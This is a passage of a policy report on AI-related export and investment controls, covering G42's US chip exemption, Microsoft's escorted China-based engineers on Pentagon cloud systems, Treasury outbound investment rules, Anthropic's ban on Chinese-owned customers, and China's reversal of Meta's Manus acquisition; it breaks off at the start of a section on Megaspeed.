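The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" by then or reapply for approval. BIS did not explain what becoming a US company means. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control specialists had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously.

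G42 could restructure by incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting its most sensitive work under a separate board that Americans control. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 has said only that it already has American shareholders and businesses and will comply with the requirements that apply to it. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring.

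Incorporation in the United States would do the least. General Aniline and Film was a Delaware company, but the American government seized it anyway because it believed Germans controlled it. An American majority owner could appoint the managers, but the servers would still be on Emirati soil, and the Nexperia dispute shows how little a distant owner can do if the local government opposes it. A separate board could help if its members could see customer records. Under any of these arrangements, someone would still have to check who was using the computers.

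### Who checks, and what happens on a breach

BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, but the officer would need G42's customer records to know who is using the chips.

Microsoft has a seat on G42's board and presumably learns a good deal about the G42 systems that run on Azure. Microsoft is a useful source of information but a poor independent auditor, because it is G42's investor and supplier and would lose money if the partnership ended. A single director is also unlikely to see which customers are using which servers.

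Microsoft's announcement does not mention penalties. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could presumably make a claim under the contract or withdraw its services. The American government could end the exemption, fine G42 or put it on the Entity List. These threats are serious because G42 relies on American chips and software. G42 also has property that the American government can reach, since Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis.

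But chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, and a harsh penalty would also hurt American companies. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster, for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and American military bases there have become more important since the Iran war began. A minor breach would probably lead to a private warning like the ones Gannon gave.

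There is very little independent evidence that G42 has kept its promises. The Wall Street Journal's account suggests that G42 did not fully keep them at first, since American intelligence found information that contradicted its claims to be distancing itself from China, but that it fixed at least some problems when Americans pointed them out, which is modestly encouraging. There seem to be no public allegations that G42 diverted the chips it received under the 2025 licence. This is weak evidence of compliance, though, because no auditor has published findings and few people outside the arrangement know what the conditions are.

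Senate staff report that Sheikh Tahnoon invested in World Liberty Financial, the Trump and Witkoff families' cryptocurrency company, and that Xiao and G42's general counsel joined its board. This does not prove that the investment affected chip policy, but it makes the government's decision to relax the rules a less convincing sign that officials had seen private evidence of G42's good conduct. Al Kaissi denies that the exemption will loosen security and says that Core42 will keep the system it designed.

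### Is a supervised partner safer?

Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser under Biden, called Microsoft's deal a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). Others in Washington argued that refusing the UAE American technology would drive it towards Beijing. Soliman (2026), a scholar at the Middle East Institute, thinks the Gulf states could pursue their AI plans without Washington, by a longer route involving China. He argues that data centres tied to American suppliers would also extend American influence across three continents. The conditions on G42 also gave American officials a say before the chips arrived, which they lacked with Megaspeed.

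How much Washington needed to offer depends on how good the Chinese alternative is. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training models. If so, the UAE had a strong reason to accept American terms, and Washington could probably have asked for more, such as published audits. Soliman would reply that China is gaining ground by producing and deploying chips in large numbers, so the American advantage may not last.

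Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, argues that China could gain access through a contractor, a cloud customer or connected hardware, even without the Gulf partner's knowledge. Dent, a fellow at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, thinks diplomatic assurances can't settle the questions about G42 and that someone has to independently verify its operations, ownership and partnerships.

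Dent's objection is stronger than it looks, because if G42 used Chinese chips, it could offer China little computing power that China lacks. With tens of thousands of the best American chips, G42 has something Chinese companies badly want. Supplying it therefore creates a greater risk of leaks than refusing it, even with good supervision. The case for supplying G42 has to rest on the wider benefits of keeping the UAE close and on supervision good enough to keep the added risk small. BIS could use the April 2027 deadline to show that supervision is that good, by making renewal depend on an independent audit of G42's customers and publishing at least a summary.

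## Microsoft and Anthropic: foreign engineers, controlled entities and customers

When Microsoft invested in G42, it promised to keep Chinese entities away from its technology in Abu Dhabi. At the time, engineers in China were helping Microsoft maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. They had been doing this for nearly a decade when ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, revealed it in July 2025.

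Export controls mostly focus on chips and the companies that buy them. But a rival can also gain from an AI developer's staff, investments and customers, and the developer usually knows far more about these than officials do.

### How digital escorts worked

The Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, a US national or a permanent resident. Many of the engineers who understood Microsoft's cloud worked in China, India and Europe, so Microsoft had Americans type commands for them.

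When a system needed attention, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the job. A "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft's conferencing software. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the department's system, which could hold material that directly supports military operations.

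The escort entering the commands therefore met the citizenship rule but often could not judge them. ProPublica found that Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, had advertised for escorts with pay starting at $18 an hour. The advertisement required a clearance and listed specific technical skills as "nice to have". The firm's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if someone sent a malicious script with a harmless name, the escorts "would have no idea". He also thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

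Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It also used automated code reviews, had an employee in the United States check requests, and kept audit logs of each session. These safeguards make sabotage harder to commit and easier to trace, but they do much less against an engineer who sends only harmless commands and remembers how the network is built.

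The arrangement came about because of cost. Indy Crowley, who handled the negotiations for Microsoft, said defence officials had suggested hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud, but Microsoft thought this would make the cloud too expensive. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". Federal guidelines for on-site maintenance already allowed foreign technicians to work under an escort, who was supposed to be technically qualified. Microsoft says it expected its escorts to have the necessary skills, but the advertisement makes that hard to believe.

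Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer in China misused the access. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, wondered whether escorting might explain some past Chinese hacking, but he offered no evidence.

### Why official oversight missed it

Microsoft says it disclosed the escorts and that the government approved them. ProPublica obtained the security plan the company gave the Defense Department in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, the plan states that "non-screened personnel" could get escorted access. It never mentions China, foreign engineers or the possibility that the escorts might work for a staffing company.

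Officials who read this could easily have assumed it meant an American employee waiting for a background check. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question". That is a little generous to Microsoft, which knew about the citizenship rule and had designed the escort system around it, and to the officials, who could have asked who these people were.

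An outside assessor was supposed to catch such omissions. Companies that sell cloud services to the government hire and pay their own assessors, and Microsoft used Kratos. Microsoft says it demonstrated escorting to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee said the company was paying for the outcome it wanted, but Kratos denies this. Even an honest assessor might not have helped much, because Kratos describes its job as checking whether a company has documented its security controls accurately.

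The department also received a direct warning in 2024, when Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and wrote to members of Congress. The inspector general of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's IT, interviewed him and three others. That August the office closed the case and referred it to DISA's management. When the reporters called the next year, a DISA spokesman said that "literally no one" seemed to know anything about escorts.

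According to ProPublica's 2026 account of the investigation, Schiller also believed that Microsoft was working with the Chinese government, but its reporters found no proof of this. His theories may have made him easier to ignore, though the inspector general's stated reason was that the complaint was a matter for management.

The reporters confirmed the story through interviews and public sources. After a source at Microsoft mentioned the arrangement in passing, they found a comment by Schiller on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. They then found the job advertisement and compiled over 100 names from LinkedIn profiles, which led them to a working escort. Microsoft's patents on escorting listed the inventors, some of whom agreed to talk. DISA acknowledged the practice only after the lead reporter suggested searching its copy of the security plan for the word "escort". Officials could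 have done all of this themselves, and they also had the authority to question Microsoft.

### What Microsoft and the Pentagon changed

Three days after the story appeared, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud. It had used a similar escort system for civilian agencies, including the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and suggested it would stop using China-based engineers for them too.

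In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft over a "breach of trust", according to ProPublica. Such a letter is less serious than the notice that can lead to the end of a contract. Hegseth conceded that Microsoft had designed the programme "to comply with contracting rules", which probably explains why he did not announce a penalty. He ordered an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code. The Pentagon has since said it cannot comment on whether the investigation found anything.

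The department kept escorting but restricted it. According to ProPublica, its September 2025 rules limit foreign support staff to people from "non-adversarial countries" and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Companies must log the commands and both participants' countries of origin. An engineer in India can therefore still send commands to an American escort, although Hegseth had written in July that no foreign engineer should ever have access.

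In December Congress put the ban into the annual defence act and required yearly briefings on how well the controls work. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) explains that the ban applies even if an American supervises the work, and that the department must review its existing cloud contracts.

ProPublica describes the law as a ban on anyone based in China and other adversarial countries, while GovWin IQ describes it as a ban on those countries' citizens. Stefanik's (2025) proposed House amendment, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, also used citizenship. The difference matters because a citizenship test would bar an engineer with Chinese citizenship who has lived in Seattle for 20 years as a permanent resident, whom the old rule allowed to work on the system. A location test would allow that engineer but bar an American who moved to Shanghai.

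The argument for a location test is that security services can most easily pressure people they can detain. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School said it would be hard for "any Chinese citizen or company" to resist a direct request from the Chinese authorities, which supports a citizenship test. Erickson saw no reason to suspect colleagues because of their country of origin. He may well be right about nearly all of them, but one engineer acting under pressure could do a lot of damage. However, a citizenship test excludes many people who left China and would never help its government.

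### When a foreign subsidiary invests in Chinese AI

The escort rules cover work on Pentagon systems, not foreign investments by Microsoft or other American companies. The U.S. Treasury has regulated some of those investments since 2 January 2025. Its *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to "U.S. persons", which include American companies and their foreign branches. A foreign subsidiary is not a U.S. person, so the rule makes its American parent responsible for it.

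A foreign company is a "controlled foreign entity" if a U.S. person holds more than 50 percent of its voting shares or of the voting power on its board. Someone who runs a fund as its general partner or investment adviser also counts as its parent, however little they own. The export rule on listed companies' affiliates starts at exactly 50 percent, so it would cover an equal partnership that this definition would exclude.

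In a chain of companies, a majority stake in an intermediate company counts as full ownership, and a smaller stake counts in proportion. If an American company owns 60 percent of a Singapore firm that owns 55 percent of a Dubai firm, the Dubai firm is a controlled foreign entity. If the American company owns only 50 percent of the Singapore firm, its share of the Dubai firm is 27.5 percent, and the Dubai firm is not controlled. Buying another 25 percent of the Dubai firm directly would raise that share to 52.5 percent and make the Dubai firm controlled.

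The rule sorts investments by what the Chinese company does, and China here includes Hong Kong and Macau. For AI, it prohibits investing in a company that develops a system:

- exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or with the intention that someone will use it for these purposes;
- with more than 10^25 computing operations in training, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

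Below these limits, the investor must notify the Treasury if training took more than 10^23 operations. Smaller systems also require notice if the developer intends them for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots, or designs them to allow military or surveillance use alongside other uses. An investment that would normally require only notice is prohibited if the company is on the Entity List or certain other government lists.

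The rule applies only to activity that involves developing the system, so a Chinese retailer that adapts someone else's model for its own internal use generally falls outside it.

### A Singapore subsidiary and a start-up in Shenzhen

Suppose an American AI company owns 70 percent of a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary buys 10 percent of a start-up in Shenzhen for $20 million. The start-up used 4 × 10^24 operations to train a model that writes product descriptions for online shops.

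The American company controls the subsidiary, and the model falls between the two general thresholds, so the parent must file a notice within 30 days of the deal closing. The notice must include the price, the reason for the deal, any board seats and a chart of who owns the start-up. The parent must also identify who uses the start-up's products, if it knows. The Treasury may ask questions or send only an automatic receipt. The investment can go ahead either way, because the notice requirement does not give the government power to block it.

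If the start-up had used 2 × 10^25 operations, the rule would require the parent to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent the investment. The Treasury would look at whether the parent had used its votes, trained the subsidiary's staff, and written and tested internal controls. This standard is much like the European Union's best-efforts duty. A parent that did nothing could face a civil penalty of up to $40 million, twice the value of the deal, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. A parent whose Singapore managers had hidden the deal from a serious compliance department would have a good defence.

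The parent's position would be worse if it had sent the $20 million to Singapore to buy the shares. The rule treats investing through an intermediary as making the investment oneself, so the parent would have broken the ban directly, and the Treasury could also force a sale. It is less clear that the Treasury could do so if the subsidiary had acted on its own, because the power to force a sale covers "prohibited transactions", which the rule defines as investments by U.S. persons.

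The answer also depends on what the American company knew. If the start-up claimed to have used 4 × 10^24 operations and the parent later discovered the higher figure, the parent would have 30 days to report it. The Treasury could still decide that the parent should have found out before the deal. Under the rule, evasive answers and a refusal to put a claim in the contract are warning signs.

If the American company owned exactly half the subsidiary, it would have no duty to stop or report the investment unless it had used the subsidiary as an intermediary. An American on the subsidiary's board still could not vote for a prohibited deal, but could stay out of the negotiations and the vote and let the others approve it. Cutting a 70 percent stake to 50 percent to escape the rule would count as evasion, though the Treasury would have to show why the company had sold.

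The rule covers shares, joint ventures, new operations in China and loans that carry a share of profits or board rights. It exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares. It generally would not stop the Singapore subsidiary from making the start-up an ordinary loan, lending it engineers or renting it servers, though export controls might cover the servers.

### The 2025 law

The outbound programme was based on an executive order, which a later president could have withdrawn. On 18 December 2025 President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the same defence act that banned the escorted engineers. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* notes that ending the programme would now effectively need Congress's approval.

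The act keeps most of the programme and extends it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (while the Maduro regime holds power there), according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). It also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, such as very fast missiles. The existing rules apply until the Treasury writes new regulations, which Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) says it must do by 13 March 2027.

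The act also directs the Treasury to look for unreported deals. The Treasury now learns of most deals only if the investor reports them, which a company helping a rival on purpose is unlikely to do. Since the act also authorises money for staff, this search may prove more useful than the longer list of countries.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

No American law generally forbids an AI developer to answer questions from a Chinese-owned company in Singapore. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, decided to refuse such customers anyway. It already barred customers in China and other "unsupported" places. In September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that companies from these places were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic said it would therefore refuse any organisation controlled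 through ownership from an unsupported place, wherever it operated.

Anthropic's ban includes companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* relays a Financial Times report that the ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. An outside commentator quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major American AI company.

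The percentage is only an example of control, so Anthropic could also refuse a firm in which a Chinese company owns 40 percent and appoints the managers. Anthropic did not explain how it counts indirect stakes. If a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a Thai firm, its stake is 36 percent if the two shares are multiplied, but a majority if each owner in the chain is treated as controlling the next company. The policy is also harder to apply to companies whose Chinese founders have moved the headquarters abroad, as Manus's did.

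Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and a Chinese parent company faces that pressure wherever its subsidiary is located. Chinese companies could also use Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. The second reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic would gain from denying its competitors a cheap way to catch up. It could still be valid, and Anthropic was also turning away paying customers.

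### What a developer can see

A government can demand ownership records and bank statements, intercept messages and punish people who lie. Anthropic can do none of this and largely has to accept what customers tell it about their owners. But it runs the service through which customers rent its models, so unlike BIS, it can see how many requests arrive, when, from which internet addresses and on which accounts. With suitable privacy safeguards, it can also examine what customers ask.

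A developer can also act on much weaker evidence than BIS, which has to follow published rules and persuade other departments before it lists a company. Anthropic can close a suspicious account the same day. But it loses some of this advantage when it sells through other companies' clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their own customers, and may know more about those customers than Anthropic does.

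### Resellers and proxy accounts

An ownership test works only on customers who apply in their own name. Suppose a Singapore firm with Singaporean owners opens an account and receives a key, a code that lets its software send requests to Claude. It then sells access to developers in Shenzhen through a relay server, which forwards their requests under the firm's key and sends back the answers. Anthropic sees a Singaporean customer at a Singaporean address. The firm would pass the ownership test honestly, but its breach is serving the developers in Shenzhen.

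RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that some individuals in China use Claude and ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country.

Anthropic's 2025 announcement gave no figures for any of this. In February 2026, the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would look normal for a small business. Anthropic said the developers used commercial proxy services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers. It said it linked the accounts by comparing internet addresses and other technical data.

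The figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot easily check them. If they are roughly right, the ownership ban did little to stop the most determined users, although some of the activity may predate it. Looking for patterns across many accounts seems to matter more here than checking who owns any one customer. It also hurts a reseller's honest customers, who lose access when Anthropic closes the reseller's accounts.

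### Nationality and collateral harm

Critics can object that the ban treats companies as suspects because of where their owners come from. As written, the policy depends on where a company is headquartered and who controls it, and does not mention the nationality of employees or individual shareholders. A Chinese citizen can still use Claude at work for a German company, but employees of a Chinese-owned company in Munich cannot, even if they are German. This is fairer to Chinese people than a citizenship rule, but it shuts out many employees who have no connection to the Chinese government.

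The argument about Chinese law is strongest when the parent can read the subsidiary's data or direct its engineers, and much weaker when the subsidiary runs its own affairs. Nexperia, for example, would fail the 50 percent test even though a Dutch court has taken away Wingtech's control. Such a company would find it harder to challenge a supplier's refusal in court than a government decision, because private suppliers can usually choose their customers.

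The ban may also help Chinese developers. RTÉ notes that the absence of American chatbots from China has spurred the growth of local models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, and Chinese-owned companies abroad now have a reason to buy them too. The size of this benefit depends on how much the Chinese-owned companies abroad were spending on Claude and how good the alternatives are. It would matter less if Anthropic's main concern is distillation, because a developer that trains its models on Claude's answers gains more from access to Claude than from a few extra customers.

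Anthropic could reduce the harm by exempting companies that can show their owner doesn't control them, as Nexperia could with a court order. But it would then have to judge documents it has no power to verify, and a Chinese group that wanted access would have a reason to produce convincing ones.

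## Manus: China's control over an AI company that moved to Singapore

Manus sells an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out jobs such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its founders moved the company from China to Singapore in 2025 and sold it to the American company Meta at the end of the year. Anthropic refuses Chinese-controlled customers wherever they are incorporated, so a Chinese founder who wants American suppliers, customers or investors has a reason to move the whole company abroad and find new owners.

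In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale of Manus, and they did. Beijing was worried, much as Washington is, that a company could use a foreign address to pass technology to a rival.

### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus started in China. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which opened in April 2022, developed the early version of the product, according to a chronology by a Chinese disputes lawyer for the legal directory Chambers. Xiao Hong, the founder, still held 28 percent of that company in early 2025. The company also had a branch in Wuhan and at one point a team of more than 50, according to 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026). Around 2023 a second company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., appeared in Singapore and became the public face of Manus.

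Manus launched in March 2025 and grew quickly. That spring the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and took a board seat. The US Treasury then asked Benchmark whether it had broken US limits on investing in Chinese technology, according to the newsletter taocomms. No public finding seems to have followed. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore, and by December it reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

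On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, and press estimates run from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The deal closed that month, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), and Meta put Manus's technology into some of its products before Beijing ruled on the acquisition.

It is unclear how much of Manus's business was still in China, which matters a great deal for the legal argument. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a New York Times report that the development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought the company. But Manus's December figures list no Chinese office.

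### The powers Beijing could have used

The Commerce Ministry was the first to respond. On 8 January 2026 its spokesman, He Yadong, said that companies must follow Chinese law when they invest abroad, export technology, transfer data across borders or take part in cross-border mergers. He Yadong also said the ministry would review the Meta deal with other departments. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, the review would cover export controls, trade in technology and outbound investment.

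The Commerce Ministry administers technology export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending abroad any technology on the government's restricted list. The Financial Times reported that officials were asking whether Manus had needed a licence to move its staff and software to Singapore. This would have been the most direct charge, but the list may not cover Manus's technology. Chambers points out that the closest entry, on speech recognition and AI interaction, covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages. Manus also doesn't train its own underlying models from scratch, so officials would have had to find something restricted in the software it builds around them.

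The data rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees, would have applied if Manus had sent personal information collected in China, or what the law calls "important data", abroad. The outbound investment rules would have applied if the Beijing company had given money, shares or intellectual property to the Singapore one without following the proper procedures. Officials have published no finding under any of the three sets of rules.

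Chinese authorities also seem to have limited the founders' movements. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave the country for the time being. *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*, a column in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报, identified them as Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao. Many later reports call this an exit ban, though Chambers notes that the Journal described it as guidance. Ignoring even guidance would be risky for an executive in Beijing. Asked about it on 2 April, the Commerce Ministry said it was not aware of the situation.

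### How a sale in Singapore became foreign investment in China

The government used its power to review foreign investment to stop the deal. An office within the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, runs these reviews under *外商投资安全审查办法* (2020), measures that took effect in January 2021. They cover foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China, including buying the shares or assets of a Chinese enterprise.

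A foreign buyer must report a deal to the office in advance if it would gain control of a business in certain fields, including important internet products and key technologies. Holding 50 percent of the shares counts as control. So does a smaller stake with enough votes to sway the board, or any other arrangement giving the buyer major influence over management, staff, finances or technology. This definition is much broader than that of the American Affiliates Rule, which counts only shares.

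The office has 15 working days to decide whether to review a deal and 30 more for a general review. If it finds a possible threat to national security, it has another 60, which it can extend. If it prohibits an investment that has already been made, the parties must sell the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment.

On 27 April 2026 the NDRC announced that the office had prohibited "foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and had ordered the parties to revoke the deal. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) adds little to this, and neither it nor the official decision gives reasons. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector. The parties could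 not challenge it, because Chinese law bars both appeals and lawsuits against these decisions.

They could have argued that the measures cover investment in China, while Meta had bought a company in Singapore. The lawyer writing for Chambers thinks the word "project" is key. On his reading, officials saw the sale as part of a single project, in which the same product, technology and team had moved from Beijing to Singapore and then to an American owner. Meta was therefore indirectly investing in something that began in China.

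This is a plausible account of what officials were thinking, but it stretches the text. If everything had left China by December 2025, it is hard to see what investment in China remained for the office to review. The natural complaint would then have been that the technology left without permission, which is a matter for the export rules. But if Manus still had a company or engineers in Beijing or Wuhan, the sale was an indirect investment in China on any ordinary reading. Outsiders can't tell which was the case because the decision does not list what the "project" included.

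In January, Geopolitechs guessed that China might not penalise Manus, partly because the company seemed to have left the country completely. Even if it had, leaving did not protect it.

### What gave Beijing its hold

A state can base a claim over a foreign company on four links. Place of incorporation did not help Beijing's claim over Manus. The owners' nationality helped a little, since Xiao is Chinese and Chinese investors held shares, but Benchmark, another shareholder, was American. Control mattered mainly because the sale would have given an American company the power to direct Manus, which prompted Beijing to act.

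Manus's Chinese origin was Beijing's strongest link to the company. The United States also relies on origin when it controls a chip made in Taiwan, but its rules cover defined items, so a seller can check in advance whether a chip is listed. Beijing claimed control over a whole business, and nobody has published a test for when a business stops being Chinese. This makes the claim harder to evade by restructuring, but founders can't know beforehand whether they have done enough to put their company beyond Beijing's control.

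Beijing also needed a way to make the parties obey. It couldn't stop an AI agent at the border, as it could Nexperia's chips, but the founders and several of their investors were in China. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from advertising in China, which Semafor suggests it may not have wanted to risk.

*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law". The dispute was over whether that included Chinese law. Meta never tested its claim by challenging Beijing, and no American or Singaporean authority appears to have found that the purchase broke the law.

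The American government has also intervened years after a purchase, ordering ByteDance, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, to sell TikTok's American business in August 2020 because of a deal made in 2017. China's reversal of the four-month-old Manus sale isn't extraordinary by comparison. But ByteDance's 2017 purchase was of an American company, so the link to the United States was much clearer than Manus's link to China. TikTok could also challenge the 2024 law that later forced a sale, and the Supreme Court explained why it ruled against the company. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the new American venture, whereas Meta had to give up Manus entirely.

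### Undoing the sale

Meta and Manus finished separating their operations in May and stopped sharing data, according to *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The founders and three earlier backers, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, bought the shares back at the same $2 billion valuation. Regulators refused to let new investors join the buyback because they wanted the company returned strictly to its original state.

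The company's ownership did not fully return to what it was before the sale. Benchmark, an earlier shareholder, left with several times the money it had invested, and Tencent took over its stake and became the largest outside investor. The company still had its headquarters in Singapore but no longer had its main American backer. Regulators might have been happy with that, though there is no evidence that they ordered it.

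On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again. It deleted data that some of them had generated since 29 December, the date of the Meta deal, and gave regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions" as a reason, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Meta's engineers had worked with the product for months, and no order can erase what they learned about how it works. As of early December, Manus had not disclosed how it and Meta had divided their intellectual property, according to 聯合新聞網's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體*.

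Manus's business recovered quickly. The company resumed independent operations on 1 September and announced on 8 October that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Its reported valuation was $4 billion, twice what Meta had got back a few months earlier. *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, an AFP article carried by Boursorama, reports that both founders attended a product launch in Singapore in September. 联合早报 reports that officials have lifted the limits on their travel.

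The company keeps its Singapore office, with a little over 100 staff, as a base for its foreign business. It is also building a team for the Chinese market, and all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing. On 30 November Xiao set up a Beijing software company that he wholly owns, according to 东方财富网's *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (2026). Its registered capital is only 1,000 yuan, so it may be only a shell for the new team.

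### Singapore's position

Singapore's merger rules are voluntary, as the trade minister, Gan Kim Yong, told parliament on 3 February in his *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* (2026), so Meta did not have to ask permission to buy a Singaporean company. The government took no public position on China's order until July, when another minister, Chee Hong Tat, said the intervention had not violated Singapore's laws, according to Caixin Global (2026).

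That is probably correct, because Beijing pressured the parties and, as far as anyone knows, took no official action in Singapore. It is still a modest defence of a company that had chosen Singapore as its home. In the Megaspeed case, by contrast, Singaporean and American officials visited a local company together.

Some Singaporeans had their own doubts about Manus. Andre Low, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would discourage companies from using Singapore as a "flag of convenience" without benefiting local workers, according to FT中文网's *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?*.

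### Chinese start-ups after Manus

Li Chao, the NDRC's spokesman, said, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment", as Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*. IBTimes UK cites reports that American investment in leading AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, now needs government approval. Li's statement could be literally true even if those reports are right, since requiring approval is different from a ban, but it would offer founders little reassurance.

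Beijing reversed Manus's sale to an American company, but Manus still has its headquarters in Singapore and sells to customers abroad. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to the Chinese internet company Alibaba, therefore went too far when he concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China". For many founders and their investors, though, the chance of a sale to an American company is a large part of the reason to move.

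The other usual way for investors to cash out is a stock market listing, and that is getting harder too. Many Chinese companies have listed in Hong Kong through an offshore holding company, a structure known as a red chip. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes China's securities regulator tightening its treatment of these structures, and 联合早报 reports that the regulator may no longer approve them at all. Manus had considered a Hong Kong listing, but the idea has gone no further.

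Relocation may still work for some companies. Semafor has argued that Manus may simply have done it wrong. Beijing would have a much weaker basis for claiming control over a team that incorporated abroad before writing any code and never employed engineers in China. Few Chinese start-ups could do that, since cheap engineering talent at home is one of their main advantages. A founder who has already built a product in Beijing could ask for a security review before selling. This would avoid having to reverse a finished deal, but Beijing might block the sale.

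Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) warns American investors that they now have to deal with both the American and Chinese governments. The Treasury might question an investment in a start-up because of its ties to China, as happened to Benchmark, and Beijing might block the start-up's sale because of the same ties.

China has since used its powers on a deal with no Chinese buyer or seller. 联合早报 reports that authorities stopped the Japanese investor SoftBank from buying the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss company, for $5.4 billion, because the sale included operations in China. SoftBank and ABB are considering leaving those operations out of the deal. Manus did not have that option, because Beijing objected to the sale of the whole business.

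## Megaspeed: a compute partner suspected of serving China

Megaspeed International, like Manus, began in China and moved to Singapore. The US government suspected that it was still serving Chinese customers, whereas Manus had run into trouble with Beijing, which did not want a company with Chinese origins to end up in American hands. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented much of the computing power to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company.

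News reports often conflate two accusations against Megaspeed. One is that it let Chinese companies use restricted chips over the internet, which was common across Asia and may have been legal at the time. The other is that it sent chips to China, which would be smuggling. Megaspeed denies breaking any law. Neither the United States nor Singapore has announced charges against the company, and no court has ruled on either accusation.

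### From 7Road to Swiftdata

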